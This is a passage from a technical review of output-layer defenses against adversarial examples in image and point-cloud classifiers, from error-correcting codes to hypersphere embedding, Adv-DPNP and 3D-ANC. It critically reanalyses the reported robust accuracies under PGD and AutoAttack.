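Song and colleagues followed two recommendations from the 2020 attack paper. They did not take a logarithm before the softmax, and they replaced the cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. But they left the tanh in place, and they don't describe running the attack toward each wrong class, repeating it from different starting points or checking for success at intermediate steps. Tramèr and colleagues had needed all of these to bring TanhEns32's accuracy below 5%.

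The tanh may matter a great deal here. If each bit trains with cross-entropy and γ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives the correct bit a probability of 0.99995. That corresponds to a raw output of about 10, where the slope of the tanh rounds to zero. Real outputs vary, but when most of an image's bits are near this value, PGD has almost no gradient to follow.

Several of their own numbers suggest that the attack was weak:

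- It left TanhEns16 with 63.1% accuracy at ε = 0.04, although Tramèr and colleagues had cut the longer version of the same design to under 5% at the smaller budget of 0.031.
- ECNN kept 71.6% at ε = 0.04 but only 59.6% at ε = 0.03 in a separate 200-step test. A larger budget can't make a network more accurate, so the attack at 0.04 missed adversarial examples for at least 12% of the pictures.
- An undefended ResNet-20 kept 10.9% at ε = 0.03, where a good attack would leave almost nothing.

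Song and colleagues tried stronger attacks in an appendix, on a version of ECNN trained with a hinge loss. PGD on the raw bit outputs left 79.1% accuracy, so removing the tanh and the decoder made the attack weaker, the opposite of its effect on Verma and Swami's network. The bit-by-bit attack of Zhang and colleagues left 81.5%. That attack has no fixed budget and had succeeded on 98.6% of pictures against Zhang and colleagues' own coded network, so the search probably stopped too early. Song and colleagues suspected that they had not tuned either attack properly and left better attacks for future work.

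The main comparison concerns adversarial training on equal parts clean and perturbed images. The perturbed images were made with 50 steps of PGD against the whole network.

| Network | PGD, 200 steps, ε = 0.03 |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 10.9% |
| ResNet-20 with adversarial training | 51.9% |
| ECNN | 59.6% |
| ECNN with adversarial training | 69.4% |

Mądry's adversarially trained network, with 45.9 million parameters, had 44.03% accuracy under a multi-targeted attack in 2019. ECNN's 69.4%, with half a million parameters, would have been a large advance and would still be within five points of the best AutoAttack score on RobustBench. The plain adversarially trained ResNet-20, about half the size of ECNN, also scored eight points above Mądry's network. Small networks usually do worse under adversarial training, so a lenient attack is the more likely explanation for both results.

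On traffic signs, ECNN correctly labeled 79.6% of 392 altered pictures, and a ResNet-20 correctly labeled 48.2%. Other researchers had made these pictures to fool a different network, so broken gradients can't have caused the difference. But pictures that fool one network often don't fool another, and this test gives little evidence of how ECNN would perform against an attacker who knows its weights.

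No one seems to have published an independent attack on ECNN. The closest evidence comes from Philippon and Gagné, who tested how much sharing layers weakens a coded network.

### Sixteen separate networks

Dietterich and Bakiri had trained every binary classifier separately. Philippon and Gagné returned to this approach, which they believed nobody had tested against adversarial examples, and gave each bit its own network, with eleven convolutional layers and one output. For comparison, they built versions in which groups of two or four bits share the first nine layers. The four-bit version with a 16-bit code closely follows the design of TanhEns16.

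The code matrices were drawn at random and rejected if they broke the design rules. In the 16-bit code, any two codewords differ in at least 8 positions, and any column differs from every other column, and from that other column's complement, in at least 3 of the ten classes. Each bit was trained with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z·a), where z is the raw output and a is the correct bit, +1 or −1. The loss is zero once z·a reaches 1, so unlike cross-entropy, it does not keep pushing the outputs further from zero.

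Their attacks followed the 2020 recipe more closely than Song and colleagues' attacks had. They ran 200 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 with the cross-entropy and with the margin loss, with and without the tanh. They also added early stopping, which counts a success at any step, as in the 2020 attack. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, they counted only changes of Euclidean length up to 1. The table gives some of the results. Both PGD columns are with early stopping and the tanh, and the last column is without the tanh.

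| Network | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Carlini–Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ensemble, 16 networks | 90.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 16 bits, four per extractor | 88.5% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 16 bits, two per extractor | 87.5% | 7.1% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| 16 bits, separate networks | 85.8% | 26.4% | 26.6% | 27.0% |
| 32 bits, four per extractor | 89.2% | 18.0% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
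| 32 bits, separate networks | 86.6% | 31.4% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| 64 bits, four per extractor | 90.2% | 31.3% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| 64 bits, separate networks | 87.5% | 34.0% | 23.6% | 16.3% |

The 1.4% for the network that resembles TanhEns16 is further evidence that the 63.1% in the ECNN paper was an artifact. Sharing blocks between classifiers also hurt at every code length, whereas Song and colleagues had found that it helped. They attributed this to overfitting in the unshared version, but a stronger attack might have reversed their result too. ECNN's classifiers share eight of nine blocks, so ECNN belongs with the weakest rows of the table, unless the better columns of its code matrix make up for the sharing.

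Philippon and Gagné also counted how many bits the attacks had flipped. With a code distance of 8, four wrong bits are enough to cause an error. In the network with shared extractors, the number of wrong bits was most often 8, so the attack typically moved the output all the way to another class's codeword. With 16 separate networks, the counts were spread out, with a small peak near four and none at 8. The attack could still fool enough networks to cause an error, but doing so no longer flipped the remaining bits as well.

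This is the best evidence so far that separating the bits gives some real robustness. An ordinary ensemble of 16 equally large networks had almost none, so the number of networks alone doesn't explain the result. However, the ordinary networks were trained with cross-entropy for 400 epochs, and the coded ones with the hinge loss for 1,000 epochs at lower learning rates. Without an ordinary ensemble trained with the same loss and schedule, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the code. The advantage was also smaller on FashionMNIST, where the coded network kept 29.0% accuracy at ε = 0.06 and the ordinary ensemble kept 10.5%.

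The 26.4% accuracy is probably still too high. Early stopping alone had lowered it from 41.1%, so on about 15% of the pictures the attack found an adversarial example and then moved off it in later steps. Philippon and Gagné used a fixed step of a third of the budget for all 200 steps, which makes this likely, and Auto-PGD shrinks its steps for this reason. They did not run AutoAttack, any black-box attack or the bit-by-bit attack, and all of their attacks were untargeted. Accuracy did fall to about 0% at ε = 0.08, so their networks pass the check that Verma and Swami's networks had failed at a far larger budget. They attacked 2,000 random test pictures instead of all 10,000, so each figure is uncertain by about two points either way.

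This kind of robustness requires a lot of computation because every prediction runs all 16 networks. Based on the layer sizes in the paper's appendix, each network has about 508,000 parameters, for a total of about 8.1 million.

### Longer codes did not help

A 64-bit code with distance 32 corrects 15 wrong bits, and a 16-bit code with distance 8 corrects three. With separate networks, the 64-bit code has higher accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, at 34.0% against 26.4% for the 16-bit code. The margin loss removes this advantage, and under Carlini and Wagner's attack the 64-bit code is worse, at 16.3% against 27.0%. With shared extractors, the 64-bit code reaches 31.3% under the cross-entropy attack, but its true robust accuracy is at most 5.6%.

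Philippon and Gagné attribute this to the code's columns. Their 64-bit code guarantees only that any two columns differ on at least one class, so some of its classifiers may be learning nearly the same task.

The linear estimate from the previous section gives another reason. With a cosine of 0.5 between the changes that flip different bits, flipping four bits takes a change 1.26 times as long as flipping one. Flipping eight takes a change 1.33 times as long, and flipping sixteen 1.37 times. Each additional bit adds less length, and the total never exceeds 1.41 times the length for one bit, however long the code is.

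Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, proved a similar limit for random errors. Their model adds noise to each binary classifier's output. If the noise is independent, the evidence separating two classes grows in proportion to their Hamming distance d, while the noise grows only with √d, so a longer code eventually averages it out. But suppose a truck-like picture causes the same bias in every classifier that should output 1 for trucks. This shared noise also grows in proportion to d, and then no code matrix can bring the error down to that of the best possible classifier.

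They also tried this on ordinary, unaltered pictures, using 8 to 12 classes from CIFAR-100 and simple classifiers on top of a pretrained network. A code with 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance had an error rate 0.2 percentage points higher. Shared errors should limit a code even more under attack, because an attacker searches for changes that make several classifiers wrong at once.

### Adversarial training, one bit at a time

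Song and colleagues generated their training perturbations by attacking the whole coded network. With a code distance of 8, such a perturbation has to fool only four of the 16 classifiers, so the other twelve may train on images that are not adversarial for them. Philippon and Gagné instead ran PGD against each classifier separately and trained it on the images perturbed to fool it. They compared the two methods on the 16-bit code with separate networks, using early-stopped PGD as the test attack.

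| Perturbations made against | PGD steps in training | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each classifier | 2 | 80.7% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Each classifier | 5 | 75.2% | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| Whole network | 2 | 80.5% | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| Whole network | 5 | 78.2% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Whole network | 10 | 77.5% | 34.8% | 36.1% |

With two steps, attacking each classifier separately gave about seven points more robust accuracy than attacking the whole network, with the same accuracy on unaltered pictures. It takes no extra computation, because both methods need a gradient from all 16 networks at every step. Using more steps against the whole network did not close the gap, which supports the explanation that many classifiers were training on harmless pictures.

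The whole-network rows are also the closest thing to a second test of ECNN's training method. They reach 34% to 36% under the cross-entropy attack, about half the 69.4% that Song and colleagues reported, but the two experiments used different codes, layers and mixes of training images.

Compared with adversarial training in general, the results are unimpressive. Mądry's 2017 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. It also classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, twelve points more than the coded network that reached 44.2% under attack. Mądry's network was more than five times as large, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the code. Philippon and Gagné did not test an ordinary network or ensemble of the same size with the same adversarial training, which would settle whether the code adds anything.

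### Codes learned from data

A network can also learn its own codewords. Shaikh's attempt at this had lowered accuracy under PGD to 13%. *Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) starts with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs to two distorted copies of the same picture and different outputs to different pictures. It adds a penalty for bits whose outputs rise and fall together over a batch, which keeps the columns of the code different from one another. The codeword of a class is then the average output over labeled pictures of that class. Its entries are real numbers rather than bits, and the network predicts the class whose codeword points in the direction most similar to its output, so these codewords are learned class centers.

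Chou and Chen compared three variants. The first freezes the codewords after the contrastive stage, the second keeps updating them during training on labels, and the third trains a new network from scratch with the updated codewords as fixed targets.

| Network, CIFAR-10 | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 86.27% | 4.63% | 0% |
| Contrastive learning without a code | 90.07% | 19.96% | 0.06% |
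| Codewords fixed after pretraining | 90.1% | 39.81% | 2.4% |
| Codewords updated during training | 90.28% | 40.77% | 3.21% |
| New network trained on the updated codewords | 84.28% | 21.94% | 14.51% |

The two variants with the highest accuracy under FGSM have almost none under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have ranked them wrongly. The variant that kept 14.51% might also do worse under a stronger attack. Chou and Chen used only these two attacks and don't report the perturbation budget or the number of steps, so readers can't compare the 14.51% with other results. On traffic signs, the same variant kept 12.96% accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 57.85%, against 92% for the standard network.

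Chou and Chen conclude that learned codes outperform hand-designed and random ones, but neither of their two baselines uses a code. They suggest adding adversarial training as a next step.

### Detecting altered pictures with a code

Some 2026 work uses codes for other purposes. *HiER-BLS* (2026) uses them to tolerate errors in a model's stored weights. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) still deals with adversarial attacks, but uses the code to detect altered images instead of correcting the answer. Its networks label every pixel of a street scene or find objects in a photo.

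The method checks whether the bits are consistent with each other, and treats a picture as suspicious if its scores need unusually large corrections to become valid probabilities. In the earlier four-bit example, the outputs 0.9, −0.8, 0.7 and −0.6 gave scores of 3.0 for cat, 0 for dog and 0.4 for truck. Divided by the number of bits, these are 0.75, 0 and 0.10, which add up to 0.85 instead of 1. The nearest valid probabilities are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, so the corrections total 0.15. If an attacker changes the third output to −0.7, the corrections total 0.20.

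They measured how often the detector scores a random altered picture above a random unaltered one, where guessing gives 50%. On street scenes, one network reached 80.4% with the code and 72.5% with ordinary outputs and a standard confidence measure. An ordinary network without a softmax, tested for the same kind of mismatch, reached 76.9%, so checking for mismatches accounted for more than half of the gain and the code for the rest.

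The attacks they list aim only to change the network's predictions. An attacker who also wanted to avoid detection would push the outputs to a wrong codeword. In the example, outputs of exactly +1, −1, −1 and +1 give truck a score of 1 and the other classes 0, so there are no errors to correct. Zhang and colleagues' bit-by-bit attack had already matched every bit of a wrong codeword on most of its CIFAR-10 pictures, though it had no fixed limit on how much each pixel could change.

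## 2020 to 2026: class centers, normalized features and adversarial training

Evenly spread class centers protect a classifier only if small changes to an image cannot move its feature vector far. Adversarial training pushes a network toward this property, so class centers that fail alone might still help an adversarially trained network. Testing this requires adversarially training two networks in the same way, one with an ordinary softmax output and one with class centers, and running the same strong attack on both.

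### The MMC loss with adversarial training

Pang and colleagues had already tried this combination when they introduced the MMC loss. With ten centers of length 10, a feature vector cannot be misclassified if it is within 7.45 of its own center, which corresponds to an MMC loss of 27.8. If training keeps the loss on a picture below 27.8 for every change within the budget, none of those changes can cause a misclassification. Cross-entropy has a similar threshold, since the true class has more than half the probability when the loss is below 0.69. The centers therefore add no new kind of guarantee, and experiments would have to show any advantage.

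ResNet-32 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 images altered by ten steps of PGD at 8/255, untargeted for some networks and targeted for others. The table gives their accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD.

| Training attack | Loss | No attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted | MMC | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |
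| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Targeted | MMC | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |

With untargeted training, the MMC loss raised accuracy by 1.1 points at the budget used in training and by 6.2 points at twice that budget. The last row looks too good because doubling the budget lowered the cross-entropy network's accuracy by 32 points and the MMC network's by only 8, which suggests that PGD missed adversarial examples. The test used the plain MMC loss, which can rise without changing the prediction. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which used the better difference losses, needed an average change of 0.73 to fool the untargeted MMC network and 0.68 to fool its cross-entropy counterpart.

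Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the MMC network with a reported accuracy of 55.0%, and its accuracy fell to 43.48%. Accuracy was 57.07% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 49.73% under the black-box attack. The black-box attack was stronger, a sign that the network still masked its gradients after adversarial training. On Mądry's network the cross-entropy attack was stronger, as is normal, with accuracy at 44.75% compared with 53.10% under the black-box attack.

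Croce and Hein did not test the matching cross-entropy network, so nobody has measured how much of the 1.1-point gain survived. They did test five other networks adversarially trained with cross-entropy, by Mądry, Rice, Engstrom, Wong and Shafahi and their colleagues, and AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracies by 2.9 to 4.7 points. A similar drop would leave Pang and colleagues' cross-entropy network at roughly 49% to 51%, well above the MMC network. The MMC network would keep a lead only if the cross-entropy network lost more than 10.4 points. The gain at 8/255 therefore probably disappeared, and the MMC loss may even have made the network less robust.

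Pang and colleagues packed features together to make up for CIFAR-10's shortage of images, whereas Carmon and colleagues (2019) added unlabeled images to the training data. Carmon's network kept 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, 16 points more than Pang's and the highest figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in Croce and Hein's tests. The two networks differ in more than their data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the extra images alone.

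### Hypersphere embedding

Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu tried a different geometry in 2020. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, kept the softmax and the learned weights but removed the lengths of the vectors. A logit without a bias term is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

W_k·f = ‖W_k‖ · ‖f‖ · cos θ_k

Here θ_k is the angle between the feature vector f and the weight vector W_k of class k. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 leaves only the cosine, so every feature vector lies on a sphere and the network picks the class whose weight vector is closest in direction. During training, the method also subtracts a margin m from the true class's cosine and multiplies all the cosines by a scale s:

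loss = −log [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / (exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{k≠y} exp(s·cos θ_k)) ]

The CIFAR-10 experiments used s = 15 and m = 0.2. In the first example, the feature vector (2, 1) has cosines of 0.949 with cat, 0.894 with dog and −0.447 with truck. The table gives the probability of cat.

| Feature vector | Ordinary softmax | Normalized, s = 15 | Normalized, with margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
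| (2, 1) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| (20, 10) | 0.99995 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Stretching the feature vector no longer makes the network more confident. With the margin, the loss penalizes this correctly classified picture as if it were misclassified until the cosine for cat exceeds the cosine for dog by more than 0.2.

Pang and colleagues' main argument concerns the inner attack, the search for a damaging change at each training step. When one wrong class r dominates the others, the gradient of the cross-entropy mostly follows the true class's lead over r, which is

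(W_y − W_r)·f = ‖W_y − W_r‖ · ‖f‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between f and W_y − W_r. An attack can reduce this lead by shortening f or by turning it. In the example, shrinking (2, 1) to (0.2, 0.1) cuts cat's lead over dog from 1 to 0.1, but the answer is still cat. Turning the vector to (2, −0.1) changes the answer to dog. Effort spent on shortening the vector is wasted, and normalization removes it from the gradient.

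To test this, they attacked a normally trained network with and without normalization in the attack loss. Accuracy fell to 62.89% with normalization and 67.09% without it after one PGD step, and to 33.75% and 50.37% after two. In adversarial training, a network trained using three PGD steps with hypersphere embedding was more accurate under 20-step PGD than one trained using seven steps without it.

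They expected normalization to help the outer training step too. A network can no longer reduce its loss by lengthening the features of easy pictures, so hard pictures have more influence. Untargeted attacks favor similar classes, turning dogs into cats more often than into planes, and this imbalance would affect the lengths of the weight vectors if normalization did not keep them equal.

They added the method to several kinds of adversarial training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 0.031 for WRN-34-10, a large network. FAB, which is also part of AutoAttack, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it.

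| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | FAB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 86.75% | 53.97% | 51.63% | 51.23% |
| With hypersphere embedding | 86.19% | 59.36% | 57.59% | 54.45% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 56.48% | 54.84% | 53.58% |
| TRADES with hypersphere embedding | 84.88% | 62.02% | 60.75% | 53.50% |

Gains of five or six points under PGD shrank to three points or zero under FAB. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with a fast form of adversarial training rose from 31.39% to 39.85% under 50-step PGD, but Pang and colleagues ran no other white-box attack on that dataset.

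They suspected that ordinary PGD might be a poor test, so they also ran PGD on the training loss, including its scale and margin. This lowered the normalized network's accuracy from 59.36% to 55.25% with 20 steps and from 57.59% to 52.54% with 500 steps. Its gains over standard adversarial training were then 1.3 and 0.9 points, respectively.

The scale probably explains much of the drop. Ordinary PGD attacked a softmax over bare cosines, which lie between −1 and 1. With ten classes, such a softmax can't give any class a probability above 45%. If two wrong classes have cosines of 0.5 and 0, the attack pulls toward the first only 1.65 times as strongly as toward the second, compared with about 1,800 times at s = 15. The unscaled attack therefore pulls toward many wrong classes at once, much like the attack on the MMC network after division by 100. The argument about the inner attack depends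 on one wrong class dominating, which doesn't happen with bare cosines.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. Under ordinary 20-step PGD, normalizing only the features gave 54.46% accuracy and normalizing only the weights gave 53.93%, about the same as normalizing neither. Normalizing both gave 58.95%. Only normalizing both confines the logits to cosines, so part of the gain may come from a weaker attack. Black-box attacks, which don't use gradients, also found small differences. Under 80 steps of SPSA, standard adversarial training kept 65.67% accuracy with the ordinary output and 65.97% with hypersphere embedding.

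Under AutoAttack, a normalized WRN-34-10 reached 53.16% accuracy and a normalized WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide, reached 53.74%. Pang and colleagues reported the second figure as the best result without extra training data, but they did not run AutoAttack on the same networks with ordinary outputs. Rice and colleagues' network, which used ordinary adversarial training, had reached 53.42% in Croce and Hein's test. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 85.34%, against 85.14% for the WRN-34-20.

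In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) provide the missing comparison on a smaller network, a ResNet-18. They trained it with each method for the same number of epochs, using Pang and colleagues' settings for s and m. On CIFAR-10, hypersphere embedding lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.20% to 47.29% and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83.78% to 80.28%. On CIFAR-100, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 24.98% to 25.73%. The large gain under PGD did not appear on either dataset. The method might still help larger networks, which they did not test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two training penalties that make more use of the angles.

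### Adv-DPNP: centers that double as weights

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues ran that comparison to test their method, Adv-DPNP (Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes). The 2016 center loss kept two vectors per class, a center and a weight vector, which could point in different directions. Adv-DPNP uses one vector c_k as both and resets its length to α = 40 at the start of every epoch. Its class probabilities are a softmax over c_k·f/α.

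The loss has three parts. One is cross-entropy plus a pull toward the true class's center:

pull loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2)·‖f − c_y‖²

Another part of the loss pushes each center away from its nearest neighbor. It sums the square roots of the coordinate differences between the two centers, averages the sums over the classes, and rewards a larger average. A square root rises most steeply near zero, so the push is strongest between centers that nearly coincide. The remaining part is the TRADES penalty on differences between predictions for clean and altered inputs.

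Each training step makes adversarial copies of the images with ten PGD steps at 8/255. Clean images update both the network and the centers, but adversarial images update only the network, because Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues did not want attacks to shift the centers. Both sets contribute to the pull loss, so the network learns to map an adversarial image of a cat close to the center learned from clean images of cats.

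The table compares Adv-DPNP with four other adversarial training methods on ResNet-18. MART puts extra weight on images that the network misclassifies. The angle is the smallest between any two class centers or, for the other methods, between any two classes' classifier weights.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, smallest angle | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
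| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.78% | 52.75% | 48.20% | 64.9° | 24.98% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28% | 50.77% | 47.29% | 73.2° | 25.73% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 53.18% | 49.00% | 74.1° | 25.06% |
| MART | 79.60% | 51.94% | 48.18% | 58.5° | 25.61% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 53.68% | 49.18% | 94.5° | 25.39% |

On CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP gained about one point of accuracy over standard adversarial training, both under AutoAttack and on unaltered pictures. It beat TRADES by only 0.18 points under AutoAttack but by 3.25 points on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, hypersphere embedding and MART were slightly more robust, while Adv-DPNP was the most accurate on unaltered pictures, at 59.77% against 57.91% for standard adversarial training. With 10,000 test pictures, each figure has a sampling error of around half a point, and Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues don't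 report how much results vary between training runs.

These small gains are more credible than the earlier ones. Adv-DPNP's accuracy was 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the standard network's accuracy dropped by almost the same amount. Running PGD on Adv-DPNP's full training loss instead of cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 53.68% to 53.39%, and running PGD for 500 steps lowered it to 52.45%.

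The widest equal spacing for ten class centers is 96.4 degrees, and Adv-DPNP nearly reached it, so its centers were close to Pang and colleagues' optimal arrangement. Its classes were also about twice as compact as those from standard adversarial training, with a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of 0.084 against 0.161 on adversarial images. Yet robust accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Some of that gain may come from other parts of the method, since Adv-DPNP also trains on clean images and borrows a penalty from TRADES. The comparison includes no network trained the same way with an ordinary output layer.

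### 3D-ANC: evenly spread outputs for point clouds

The largest gain claimed for evenly spread outputs since 2020 comes from *3D-ANC*, which uses no adversarial training. It classifies objects given as 2,048 points in space, which an attacker can shift, add to or delete. The method fixes the angles between the output layer's weight vectors so that every pair has the same cosine, −1/39 for 40 classes, as in neural collapse. Training may rotate the arrangement but cannot change its shape. This helps because some classes have over ten times as many examples as others, and a fixed orientation lowered accuracy on unaltered objects in some networks.

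The main loss has no softmax. For a feature vector f and the true class's weight vector w, it is

dot loss = (w·f − P)² / (2P)

where P is the largest value that the product can take, given limits on the two lengths. The loss reaches zero only when f points along w at full length. After ten of the 60 epochs, training adds a second loss with a weight of 5. It rewards a high cosine between f and the average feature vector of its own class, and a low cosine with the nearest other class's average. A preprocessing step also deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbors.

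The designers trained three networks with and without the method on ModelNet40, a dataset of 40 object categories. The table gives average accuracy over five attacks, then accuracy with the method under the most damaging of the nine attacks they ran.

| Network | No defense, average | Adversarial training, average | 3D-ANC, average | 3D-ANC, worst attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 39.5% | 25.3% | 78.8% | 53.0% |
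| DGCNN | 27.2% | 28.6% | 80.9% | 28.4% |
| PCT | 47.5% | 41.4% | 77.3% | 24.6% |

The last column is the better guide because an attacker would choose the most damaging attack, but even its figures are only upper bounds. The most damaging attack on all three networks limits the directions in which points may move. On PCT, a rival defense, PAGN, had a worst result of 33.9%, better than 3D-ANC's.

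The adversarial training baseline was also poor. It fine-tuned existing networks on examples from a single attack, and two of the three networks ended up less robust than with no defense. The comparison therefore doesn't show that evenly spread outputs beat good adversarial training. Some of the attacks were weak too. For example, an undefended PointNet still had 64.4% accuracy under an attack that shifts points.

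Without the rotation or the second loss, the output layer raised PointNet's average by 38.1 of the full 39.3 points. On images, a similar combination of evenly spread centers and a loss without softmax had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. All nine attacks on 3D-ANC were untargeted, whereas Tramèr and colleagues attacked the MMC centers by aiming at one wrong class at a time. Until someone tries that with 3D-ANC's weight vectors, the point-cloud results are as uncertain as the MMC results were in 2019.

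### Gains under PGD and under AutoAttack

For images, the table gives each method's change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a softmax network with standard adversarial training. The re-run rows come from the ResNet-18 experiments of Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues.

| Method | Dataset | Change under PGD | Change under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMC loss, untargeted training | CIFAR-10 | +1.1 | No matching baseline, probably negative |
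| Hypersphere embedding, original | CIFAR-10 | +5.4 | No matching baseline |
| Hypersphere embedding, re-run | CIFAR-10 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| Hypersphere embedding, re-run | CIFAR-100 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Adv-DPNP | CIFAR-10 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Adv-DPNP | CIFAR-100 | +1.6 | +0.4 |

No output-layer change has a confirmed gain above one point under AutoAttack. TRADES, which keeps an ordinary output layer, gained 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 in the same experiments, so changes to the output layer have helped about as much as other small changes to adversarial training. Hypersphere embedding's gains on ImageNet and 3D-ANC's on point clouds are much larger, but they were measured with weaker attacks.

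A better experiment would change only the output layer. Khan and colleagues did this in November 2026 for the networks they had trained with a penalty on feature movement. They compared three output layers on the same frozen features: the original linear layer, a linear support vector machine (which separates classes by the widest gap), and a nearest-prototype classifier. They did not use adversarial training or AutoAttack. No one seems to have published the same comparison on a frozen adversarially trained network, where any difference in AutoAttack accuracy would come from the output layer alone.
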